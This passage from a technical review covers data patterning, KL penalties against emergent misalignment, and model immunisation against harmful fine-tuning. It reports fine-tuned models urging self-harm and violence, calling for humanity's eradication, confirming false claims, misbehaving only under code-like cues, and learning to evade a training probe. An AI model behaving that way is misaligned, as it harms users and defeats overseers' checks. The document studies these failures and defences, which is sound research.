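so we remove one point of X and add three points of Y. According to the Bayesian formula, with equal losses and 200,000 examples, this would multiply the odds in favour of A by √200,000, or about 447.

Many different changes to the data would have the same predicted effect, because real datasets have far more examples than properties to control. The pseudo-inverse gives the change with the smallest sum of squares, just as gradient descent from zero finds the smallest-norm fit in least squares. If one property has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two examples and we want to raise it by 5, the smallest such change adds 0.6 of the first example and 0.8 of the second.

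The calculation becomes less reliable when two solutions respond to the data in nearly the same way, because favouring one then takes a large change to the data. If X and Y instead raised B's coefficient by 0.29 and 0.11, we would have to remove 12.5 points of X and add 37.5 points of Y. The prediction is only reliable for small changes, so it might not hold for one this large.

### Strengthening or suppressing a circuit

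Wang and Murfet first tried to control when a language model develops an induction circuit, which continues sequences that have already appeared in a text. The circuit uses attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A head in an early layer attaches to each word a record of the word before it. A head in a later layer uses these records to find the word that followed the earlier "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" a more likely continuation.

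Their model had 3 million weights and two layers with eight heads each. For every token in a large sample of the training text, they computed a susceptibility for each of the 16 heads, then looked for the main patterns in how these numbers varied across tokens. The second strongest pattern, which explained only about 2% of the variation, connected repeated sequences in the text with the heads of the induction circuit. According to the equation, reweighting tokens by how strongly they show this pattern should therefore strengthen or weaken the circuit.

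They multiplied the loss on the most strongly linked tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left the loss on unlinked tokens unchanged, and used intermediate weights for tokens in between. For each setting, they trained four new models for up to about 20,000 steps. With a weight of 0, the induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger than in the unmodified models. The unmodified models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three.

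The changes also had drawbacks. In the runs compared, the unmodified model had the lowest loss on the original text and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest. Suppressing the circuit also altered how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

This is a fairly easy test of patterning. An induction circuit lowers the loss on repeated sequences, so a model gains little from developing one if the tokens in those sequences don't count towards the loss. A simple rule that reweighted every repeated pair of words might have done as well, but the four settings don't include such a comparison. In two smaller tests, Wang and Murfet edited the data by hand. Shortening long runs of spaces removed the model's distinctive pattern of responses to such runs, and adding long runs of closing curly brackets created a similar pattern for brackets.

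*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), an independent study using another method, found a weaker effect on the same kind of circuit. It applied influence functions, which estimate the effect of an example from gradients and an approximate inverse of the Hessian, to four Pythia language models with 14 to 160 million weights. Deleting the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data in the period when induction heads form, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating those examples sped it up. Doing the same with random examples had little effect.

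But the heads eventually reached similar strength in all these runs. They kept developing even when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the examples for part of that period. The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code, but ordinary text also contains enough repetition to produce the circuit, though more slowly. Wang and Murfet nearly prevented it from forming by removing the loss on strongly linked tokens throughout the training data. If much of the data supports a circuit, changing a small part of the data is more likely to affect when the circuit forms than whether it forms.

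### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

Wang and Murfet's second experiment tests whether data can determine which of two algorithms a network learns. The network reads a sequence of up to 40 brackets and decides whether they are correctly nested, as in (()()). Li and colleagues (2025), who designed the task, excluded from the training data every wrongly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as )(.

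When the training data omits sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are wrongly nested, a network can get every training example right either by comparing the numbers or by checking the nesting. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned. Its accuracy is close to 0 if it counts, because it accepts them, and close to 1 if it checks the nesting, because it rejects them.

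To find examples that affect the two solutions differently, Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training sequences in 30 of Li's trained networks. They compared the three networks with the highest accuracy on the omitted sequences, about 0.91 each, with the three lowest, which scored between 0 and 0.11. Two recognisable kinds of sequence stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()()))). The measurements predicted that adding them would raise the LLC of the nesting solution.
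- "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one type than the other, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones, as in ))(()). The measurements predicted that adding them would raise the LLC of the counting solution.

Both rules reject all these sequences, so adding them makes neither rule wrong. Wang and Murfet generated more of each kind and built two new datasets from the original 200,000 sequences, half of which were incorrect. For the first dataset, they replaced 36,600 incorrect sequences with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For the second, they removed 67,100 incorrect sequences and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten sets of starting weights and ten orderings of the data.

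| Training data | Predicted effect | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested added | Raise the LLC of nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Almost equal added | Raise the LLC of counting | Fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

With the almost nested sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. The susceptibilities had correctly predicted that these sequences would favour counting over nesting. Someone choosing data by intuition might have added them to teach nesting, since they look like instructive near misses.

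The almost equal sequences made nesting more common, but many networks still counted. Data selection was therefore much less reliable at producing nesting, the rule the task was meant to teach, than at eliminating it. Wang and Murfet attribute this difference to how rare the two kinds of sequence are. Only about 500 in 100,000 random sequences are almost nested, compared with about 3,700 that are almost equal, so the original data already contained more of the almost equal kind.

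### A correct result from a wrong prediction

The almost equal sequences favoured nesting because they gave both solutions more freedom, and nesting more than counting. They had been expected to make the counting solution more constrained. The difference between the coefficients therefore moved in the intended direction, even though the coefficient for counting moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

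Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. A susceptibility is the slope of the response at the original data, and the response can curve away from that slope as the data changes further. For example, if a coefficient changes by 0.2h − h², where h is the size of the change in the data, the slope at zero is positive, but at h = 0.5 the coefficient has fallen by 0.15. The actual change was large, since almost equal sequences made up roughly 70% of the incorrect examples in the new dataset.

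The calculation also leaves out part of the effect, whatever the size of the change. It measures a property defined using the original average loss, whereas the coefficients Wang and Murfet checked afterwards use the loss on the new data. For example, if the average loss is w² and the loss on an added example is 2w², the susceptibility is negative, but the exact coefficient stays at ½ because every positive multiple of w² has the same coefficient.

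Susceptibilities are therefore more useful for choosing which data to try than for predicting what those data will do. Remeasuring the coefficients of existing solutions on the new datasets did correctly predict the direction of the effect in both retraining experiments, which supports the idea that the coefficient influences which solution training finds. But the new sequences also changed the gradients throughout training, which could have favoured one rule for other reasons. A dataset with as many duplicated sequences that left the difference between the coefficients unchanged would have helped to separate these explanations.

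### What the designer must know beforehand

The bracket experiment relied on knowledge that designers often lack. Wang and Murfet knew there were two algorithms, had trained networks that used each, and could use the omitted sequences to tell the algorithms apart. A designer who has those sequences and their correct labels can add them to the training data, and counting will then no longer fit the data. This is like adding a round green object to the shape-and-colour example.

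Patterning would be more useful if the designer could recognise an unwanted solution but could not produce enough correctly labelled examples to rule it out. Even then, at least one training run must already have reached each solution, including the good one, because susceptibilities describe the landscape around existing weights.

Measuring the susceptibilities also took a lot of compute. The induction experiment needed about 7.7 billion forward passes (evaluations of the network on a sample), roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the compute needed to measure a model grows more slowly than the compute needed to train it. They also suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

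### A test on reward models

In September 2026, the same two researchers and a colleague applied patterning to a much larger model without needing an example of each solution (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning in Practice*). It was a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. They trained it from Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion weights, on 74,508 pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. Reward models trained on such pairs often learn to prefer long or heavily formatted answers.

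To measure this bias, they used RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is correct. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Easy pairs, the wrong answer is in Hard pairs, and the two answers match in style in Normal pairs. They measured the losses on these three groups instead of LLCs. They aimed for a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower loss on Normal and Hard pairs, calculated a weight for every training pair, and trained the model again. About 5% of the weights were negative, and they swapped the better and worse answers in those pairs.

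A second version set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question, fifteen in all. The table shows average accuracy over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
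| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose 14.2 points on Hard pairs, fell 14.0 points on Easy pairs and hardly changed on Normal pairs. The model therefore relied less on style but did not become better at judging content. This is still a reduction in bias, since the original model did worse than guessing when style and correctness conflicted.

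The reweighting also had a harmful side effect. Some RM-Bench questions, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, sound dangerous but are harmless and should be answered. Accuracy on the Easy pairs of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was marked as better than a short refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, partly because the better answer was longer. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on Hard pairs. Researchers can inspect and correct an intervention like this because each weight belongs to a particular example.

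Without any new measurements, the same weights also raised accuracy on Hard pairs in other models. The gain was 16.0 points in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points in one with 27 billion, but only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family. Measuring susceptibilities once on a small model might therefore be enough for larger models in the same family. This would save computing time, since the measurements for the 9-billion-parameter model took about 2,000 hours on high-end chips.

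These results are not an independent replication. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure success, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. They acknowledge that the changes were again too large for the linear theory's guarantees to apply, and that the theory gave them only a direction, which they had to show was useful by experiment. Other methods can achieve as much or more. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model without retraining it, gained up to 13.2 points on Hard pairs in a different model. A Llama-based model trained on a set of 40 million preference pairs reached 93.5%.

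### Adjusting the data while training runs

In all these patterning experiments, the researchers measured finished solutions and fixed the new data before retraining began. However, the solution a network reaches may depend on what happens much earlier in training. Wang and Murfet propose measuring during training and adjusting the data as structure develops. Small changes to the data during a few critical periods might then be enough, and training could finish on the original data. They have not yet tested this.

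Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the measurements may not always need frequent updating. When they replaced the influential examples from one part of training with those from earlier or later parts, the replacements also promoted induction heads better than random examples did. Synthetic examples based on patterns found in their smallest model strengthened the heads in all four models, by 10% to 16% at the end of the test period. But induction is a simple pattern that recurs throughout ordinary text, and rarer behaviours may depend more on timing.

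Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, proposes a more direct form of feedback in its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The approach, partly inspired by patterning, aims to control what a model learns from each example, not only how much the example counts. For instance, training on mathematics written in pirate slang teaches both the mathematics and the slang. Goodfire wants to break each weight update into recognisable parts and keep only the part that teaches mathematics.

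According to the essay, simply removing the part of the gradient associated with slang does not work, because the model learns to represent slang in another way. A similar problem arises when designers train a model against a probe, a small classifier that detects some behaviour from the model's internal activity. The model can learn to evade the probe without changing the behaviour. Goodfire reports that, when training a model to make fewer false statements, it avoided this problem by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. This is the company's own account, and the essay gives no detailed results.

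This kind of feedback also makes the finished model harder to check. If designers use a measurement to steer training, a good score on it is no longer independent evidence that the model learned what they intended. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute during training and different, more thorough ones for testing, but acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent information could miss the same problems. The parts of a model can also change their function as training continues, so a measurement that is accurate at one step may be inaccurate later.

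## Can a penalty stop a language model from generalising too broadly?

Reweighting the data requires measuring each example's effect. A designer can instead leave the data unchanged and add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other inputs. Researchers have tested such penalties mainly against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area starts to behave badly in unrelated areas.

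### Two ways to fit the same examples

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and called for the eradication of humanity. Other groups have since produced the effect with bad medical, legal and financial advice, and in models with only half a billion weights.

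The insecure code fits both a narrow rule, to write unsafe code when asked for code, and a broad one, to be harmful whatever the question. Like shape and colour in the example of the round red object, the two rules differ only on inputs outside the training data.

Training tends to find the broad rule. Soligo and colleagues (2026) report that the broad solution requires a smaller change in the weights and is more stable, according to the summary in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026). A linear model shows how this can happen. In this model, the weight v controls harmfulness in code, and the weight u controls harmfulness everywhere and acts on a feature twice as strong. The output is therefore v + 2u for a code request and 2u for any other question, where 1 is fully harmful. Fine-tuning on harmful code requires only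 that v + 2u = 1. Gradient descent from zero ends at v = 0.2 and u = 0.4, as in the earlier example with redness recorded as 2, so the output for unrelated questions is 0.8. The narrow fit, v = 1 and u = 0, has a squared norm five times as large.

### What a KL penalty charges for

Unlike weight decay, a KL penalty charges for changes in the model's output probabilities:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{narrow}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{outside}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

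The first term is the ordinary loss on the narrow data. In the second term, p_θ₀ stands for the original model's probabilities, p_θ for the current model's, and x for an input from outside the narrow area. The KL divergence is the sum of p_θ log(p_θ/p_θ₀) over all possible outputs, and it is zero if both models give the same probabilities. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose each question has only two possible answers, one harmful and one harmless, and the original model gives the harmful one 1% of the time.

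| Model | Harmful answers to code requests | Harmful answers about making money | KL on code requests | KL on money questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow solution | 90% | 1% | 3.82 | 0 |
| Broad solution | 90% | 20% | 3.82 | 0.43 |

With λ = 0.1, a penalty on the money questions adds 0.043 to the loss of the broad solution and nothing to that of the narrow one. The two losses were equal without the penalty, so the narrow solution now has the lower loss. A penalty on the code requests adds 0.382 to both, so it doesn't favour either solution, and it penalises the change that fine-tuning is supposed to make. With λ = 1, the sum of the cross-entropy and this penalty is lowest when the model gives the trained answer only about 28% of the time.

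### Five defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues nevertheless computed their KL penalty on the fine-tuning data themselves. Their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looked for defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on four datasets of 5,400 subtly harmful answers each, covering code, law, medicine and security. The conference abstract lists four defences, and the full paper adds inoculation prompting:

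- The KL penalty used λ = 0.1.
- LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal activity instead of its outputs.
- Persona-vector steering adds a pattern of internal activity typical of "evil" answers during training, so that the weights don't have to produce it themselves.
- Interleaving mixes in ordinary helpful answers, here an extra 5% of data.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, so that the harmful answers follow from the instruction.

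Interleaving++, another version of interleaving, leaves out refusals and selects helpful answers that are much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model. The broad solution fits these examples badly, so they help rule it out, just as the round green object ruled out reliance on shape.

To measure broad harm, they asked the model eight open questions, each in three formats. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also checked whether the model had learned the narrow behaviour, as a stand-in for any unusual behaviour a customer might want to teach. The first three columns of the table average their results over the four datasets. The last column shows accuracy on a harmless task, algebra in which the meanings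 of the plus and times signs are swapped.

| Defence | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Incoherent, unrelated questions | Misaligned, trained area | Swapped algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
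| Interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 28.5% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

The KL penalty removed most of the broad harm and kept the answers coherent, but it also cut the narrow behaviour by almost half. Its effect depended heavily on λ. For medical advice, λ = 0.03 reduced the broad harm from 19.8% to 10.3% and left the narrow behaviour intact. Raising λ to 0.3 eliminated the broad harm but also reduced the narrow behaviour from 51.7% to 6.6%.

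The two-answer example does not explain why the broad harm fell proportionally more than the narrow harm. The real solutions may differ slightly even on the training data, or a weaker version of the lesson may be enough to bring answers to unrelated questions above the cut-off of 30.

The penalty failed at swapped algebra because the original model is almost certain what a plus sign means, so reversing its answers incurs a large penalty. On questions in Faroese, where the original model had no such certainty, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. In a test with reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 90.7% to 87.7%. Persona vectors, at the strength used in the table, lowered it to 38.3%, below the 66.3% the model scored before training.

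Kaczér and colleagues recommend Interleaving++, but most of these figures come from single runs, and its lead over the KL penalty did not hold in a larger model with 32 billion weights. In that model, average broad harm was 30.3% without a defence, 4.5% with Interleaving++ and 2.8% with the KL penalty. Raising the extra data from 5% to 50% reduced the harm with Interleaving++ to 0.3%. The KL penalty again removed more than half of the narrow behaviour.

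### Penalising changes on outside data

In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested the kind of penalty in the equation above, computed on separate examples of good behaviour. They compared it with six other methods. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and gave each method about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

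Simply mixing these examples into the training data did not protect the model on unrelated questions. Counting them more heavily did, but the model then learned less of the medical task. Every method involved a trade-off between this protection and learning the task. The two best compromises came from the KL penalty and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. More elaborate methods, such as restricting the weight updates to a "safe" subspace, did worse.

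One likely reason for the difference is that mixing trains the model to reproduce particular answers, which it can memorise. The KL penalty compares the model's probabilities for every possible next word with the original model's, so each example constrains the model more.

Azarbal's finding that mixing failed seems to conflict with Kaczér's results, where about 270 extra examples removed 88% of the broad harm. Differences in the data and the scoring may explain this. Only 221 of Azarbal's examples were distinct, and a more varied dataset worked better. Azarbal and colleagues also counted any answer scoring below 80 as misaligned, so their measure included mild harm that Kaczér's cut-off of 30 excluded.

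The second experiment used a smaller model, Gemma 2B, and training data that contained no bad behaviour. Users either asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers or proposed a correct answer and asked the model to confirm it. Because these users were never wrong, the model learned to agree, and it began to confirm false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The protective data showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. The KL penalty again looked promising, but gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that affects the protective examples, gave the best result, though the uncertainty was large even with six runs per method.

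The choice of outside data mattered in both experiments. For example, only corrections about common divisors prevented false agreement about them. Azarbal and colleagues reproduced the problem in a toy task where a model learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word. When they then reversed the colours for words describing positive emotions, accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category mostly restored accuracy only on that word. With five words, accuracy also improved on other categories, but it recovered least on negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the reversed one. These tests added data instead of a penalty, but a penalty has the same limit because it can separate two solutions only on inputs where it compares them.

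### Can training reach the narrow solution by another route?

A KL penalty changes the loss landscape. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether training could reach a less misaligned solution by taking a different path through the unchanged landscape. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it at intervals, or raised and lowered it in cycles.

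The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions. A large gap in behaviour would suggest that the better run had found a different solution. The gaps were small and shrank with more questions, as one would expect if they came from sampling noise. In most cases, misalignment rose as training loss fell.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may have ended at the same minimum, or at different minima that are all misaligned. Either outcome would fit the claim that the broad solution is easier to reach, but the experiment used only one model and one dataset and did not vary the optimiser or the starting point.

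Soligo and colleagues found that a KL penalty could suppress the broad misalignment, but that the misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty. This suggests that the narrow solution exists but is fragile. In the linear example, plain gradient descent would stay at the narrow fit once the penalty was removed, but weight decay would slowly move the weights back towards the broad one. A developer who used a penalty during one stage of training could therefore lose its benefit in the next.

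### How robust is the effect?

These comparisons all assume that the misalignment scores measure harmful generalisation from the training data. Domingues and colleagues warn that the scores depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs, and that they can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. Two models with the same score can also misbehave in quite different ways.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce similar rates of misaligned answers. Among coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned in models trained on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% in models trained on scatological preferences, compared with Kaczér's figure of 4.0% for insecure code. In Kaczér's experiments, even secure code raised the rate from 0.1% to 1.3%, so part of the effect of insecure code may come from fine-tuning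 in general, which can erode a model's earlier safety training.

The evidence from bad advice is much stronger. Training on harmful legal, medical and security advice led to rates of 20% to 26%, while training on good advice in the same areas led to rates below 0.4%. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and also found almost no effect when they trained on the same prompts with harmless answers.

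*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, July 2026) questions how easily the effect can be reversed. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of bad advice hardly affected it, as if it had returned to a stable basin where it behaves well. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

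Earlier work had also reported that the fine-tuned weights change direction abruptly when misalignment appears, which could mean that training has moved from one solution to another. Rao and colleagues saw one such change, but it did not happen when the behaviour changed. Their results do not settle whether several solutions fit the data, but they remove two pieces of evidence for a sharp boundary between an aligned basin and a misaligned one.

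*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, August 2026) gives a reason to think of the spread as gradual. The researchers measured how similar the original model's internal activity on each test question was to its activity on the fine-tuning prompts. The further a question was from the training data by this measure, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This figure uses the best layer for each combination, which makes the relationship look stronger, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

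Changing the format of the data but keeping its content, for example by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The misaligned models did not all share one internal direction for misalignment. Removing a medical model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of bad answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

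Many solutions therefore probably fit the data, not just one narrow and one broad one. They differ in how far the harmful behaviour spreads and which questions it affects. This makes it harder to choose outside data for a penalty, because the questions most at risk are those closest to the examples the model is supposed to learn from.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that protective data can fail if they are too different from the training data. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked for them in a template resembling the code in the training data. Models fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when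 the prompt contained cues resembling the insecure-code data. Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness.

A KL penalty computed only on ordinary chat would probably leave the same gap, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test one. The penalty would not discourage harmful answers in a code template unless the outside data included harmless questions in that format. Interleaving++ also protects the model by mixing in helpful examples, so its low score on the standard questions doesn't rule out misalignment that appears only with the right cue.

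## Can a model be left where harmful fine-tuning makes little progress?

A KL penalty or protective data helps only if the person who fine-tunes the model uses it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model on harmful examples with an ordinary loss. In model immunisation, the developer tries to train the model before release so that later fine-tuning on a harmful task is slow, while fine-tuning on other tasks stays easy. The developer chooses the starting point on the loss landscape of someone else's training, but not the data, the optimiser or the number of steps.

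### What the condition number guarantees

Suppose the loss curves upward in every direction, with curvatures between σ_min and σ_max, so that the condition number κ is σ_max/σ_min. In a bowl-shaped valley, a step of gradient descent with learning rate 1/σ_max multiplies the displacement along each direction of curvature by at most 1 − 1/κ. The same factor appears in the general bound for such losses:

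$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2,$$

where w* is the solution and w_t the weights after t steps. At κ = 10, the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in squared distance within about 44 steps. At κ = 1,000, it takes about 4,600 steps to guarantee the same reduction. This suggests immunising a model by raising κ for the harmful task.

But the bound is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't guarantee that training will be slow. For the earlier bowl ½(100u² + v²), where κ = 100, the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error within about 460 steps. A run from (0, 1) takes 230 steps to achieve that reduction, and a run from (1, 0) reaches the solution in one. From (1, 1), a single step cuts the loss from 50.5 to 0.49, because nearly all of the loss comes from the steep direction. Someone training a model for harm wants a low loss and has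 no reason to care how far the parameters still are from the solution.

### Raising the condition number for one task

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) defined the idea precisely in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. They assume the attacker keeps the model's feature extractor fixed and trains only a new linear layer on top of it. The extractor is immunised if it makes κ for the harmful task much higher than it would be on the raw inputs, does not raise κ for the original task, and still lets the model do well on that task.

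For a linear extractor θ and squared error, the Hessian of the new layer is, apart from a constant factor,

$$H = \theta^\top K\,\theta, \qquad K = X^\top X,$$

where the rows of X are the task's inputs. Suppose there are two input features, and K has diagonal entries 100 and 1 for the harmful task but 1 and 100 for the original one, with zeros elsewhere. Both tasks then have κ = 100. If the extractor multiplies the first feature by 10, the harmful task's curvatures become 10,000 and 1, while the original task's become 100 and 100. So κ rises to 10,000 for one task and falls to 1 for the other.

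If both tasks had the same K, any extractor that slowed one would also slow the other. K depends only on the inputs, not the labels, so in this linear setting learning to answer a set of dangerous requests has the same condition number as learning to refuse them.

Zheng and colleagues add two regularisation terms to the ordinary loss on the original task. If no curvature is zero, the terms are

$$R_{\text{ill}}(H_{\text{harmful}}) = \frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2}, \qquad R_{\text{well}}(H_{\text{original}}) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}}{2},$$

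where the bar denotes the average squared curvature of the Hessian in question. Lowering the first term pushes the smallest curvature away from the average, and lowering the second pulls the largest towards it. For curvatures of 3 and 1, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 2. For two equal curvatures, the first is infinite and the second is zero. They proved that a small enough step on either term alone changes κ in the intended direction, if the extreme curvature is unique. The proof does not cover training on both terms and the ordinary loss together.

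The experiments used harmless stand-ins for the harmful task. The table shows the factor by which immunisation multiplied each condition number. The baseline is the raw inputs for linear models and the model before immunisation for the two deep networks. ViT is a vision transformer, and the original task for both deep networks was ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

| Model | Stand-in for the harmful task | κ, harmful task | κ, original task | Accuracy on original task |
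|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Predicting house prices | × 18.9 | × 0.053 | – |
| Linear | Recognising a digit | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | – |
| ResNet-18 | Recognising car models | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Guessing a photograph's country | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT | Recognising car models | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT | Guessing a photograph's country | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

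The condition numbers moved in the intended directions in every row, and the new layer learned the car models more slowly than it did with the alternative methods. But the number of steps in the bound grows roughly in proportion to κ, so the ResNet-18 figures correspond to only two or three times as many steps. Zheng and colleagues summarise each result by dividing the harmful task's multiplier by the original task's, and this ratio can be high even when the defence is weak. On house prices, a simpler method raised κ for the harmful task by only half but scored 93, mostly because it made the original task easier.

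### Plateau regions

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, argue that a high condition number is necessary for slow training but not sufficient. It is necessary in the setting of the bound, because a low κ guarantees fast convergence at a suitable learning rate. To guarantee slowness, one needs a lower limit on the loss that remains. For a loss that curves upward everywhere, a step of gradient descent satisfies

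$$L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_{t+1}) \le \eta\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2,$$

so a small gradient means little progress. In the bowl with a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is about 100 at (1, 1), where the actual drop is 50, and 0.01 at (0, 1), where the drop is just under 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues extend this reasoning to many steps. Their lower limit on the remaining loss is higher when κ is large and when the gradients along the way are small.

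They therefore want the released model to sit on a plateau, a region where the harmful loss is high but its gradient is small. The model can be far from learning the harmful task even when the gradient is small, because the remaining loss can be as large as the squared gradient length divided by 2σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest curvature. For a gradient of length 0.1 and a smallest curvature of 0.0001, that is 50. The plateau is meant to slow harmful training, unlike flat pretraining, which protects wanted abilities from later changes to the weights.

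A plateau is not sufficient either, because a larger learning rate can make up for smaller gradients. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this objection to flattening the landscape in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. A steep direction can prevent the larger steps, because gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above 2/σ_max. Combining the two could slow training, since the steep direction would limit the learning rate and the plateau would limit progress at that rate.

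The theorem also assumes that the loss curves upward everywhere, in which case the gradient never grows during gradient descent at a stable learning rate. A neural network's loss doesn't have this shape, so the gradient can grow as training leaves a plateau. For example, the toy loss (ab − 1)² is nearly flat around its saddle at the origin. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent from (0.01, 0.01) halves the loss in 44 steps. Starting from (0.0001, 0.0001) makes the initial gradient 100 times smaller, but halving the loss still takes only 92 steps because the gradient grows exponentially as the weights move away from the saddle.

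### Testing plateaus in language models

Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, trains a language model to refuse harmful requests and adds terms for both properties. The plateau term takes a trial step of fixed length ρ down the gradient of the harmful loss and penalises the resulting drop in that loss, which is about ρ times the gradient's length. The term gives more weight to the examples whose loss drops most.

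Computing the Hessian of a language model would take too much compute, so BECON uses a rough substitute. It splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes the squared length of each group's gradient. The largest value gives a lower limit on an estimate of σ_max, and the smallest gives an upper limit on the corresponding estimate of σ_min. Training pushes the largest value up and the smallest down, which partly conflicts with the plateau term, since that term shrinks harmful gradients. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, κ rose when the curvature was measured for one small set of added weights.

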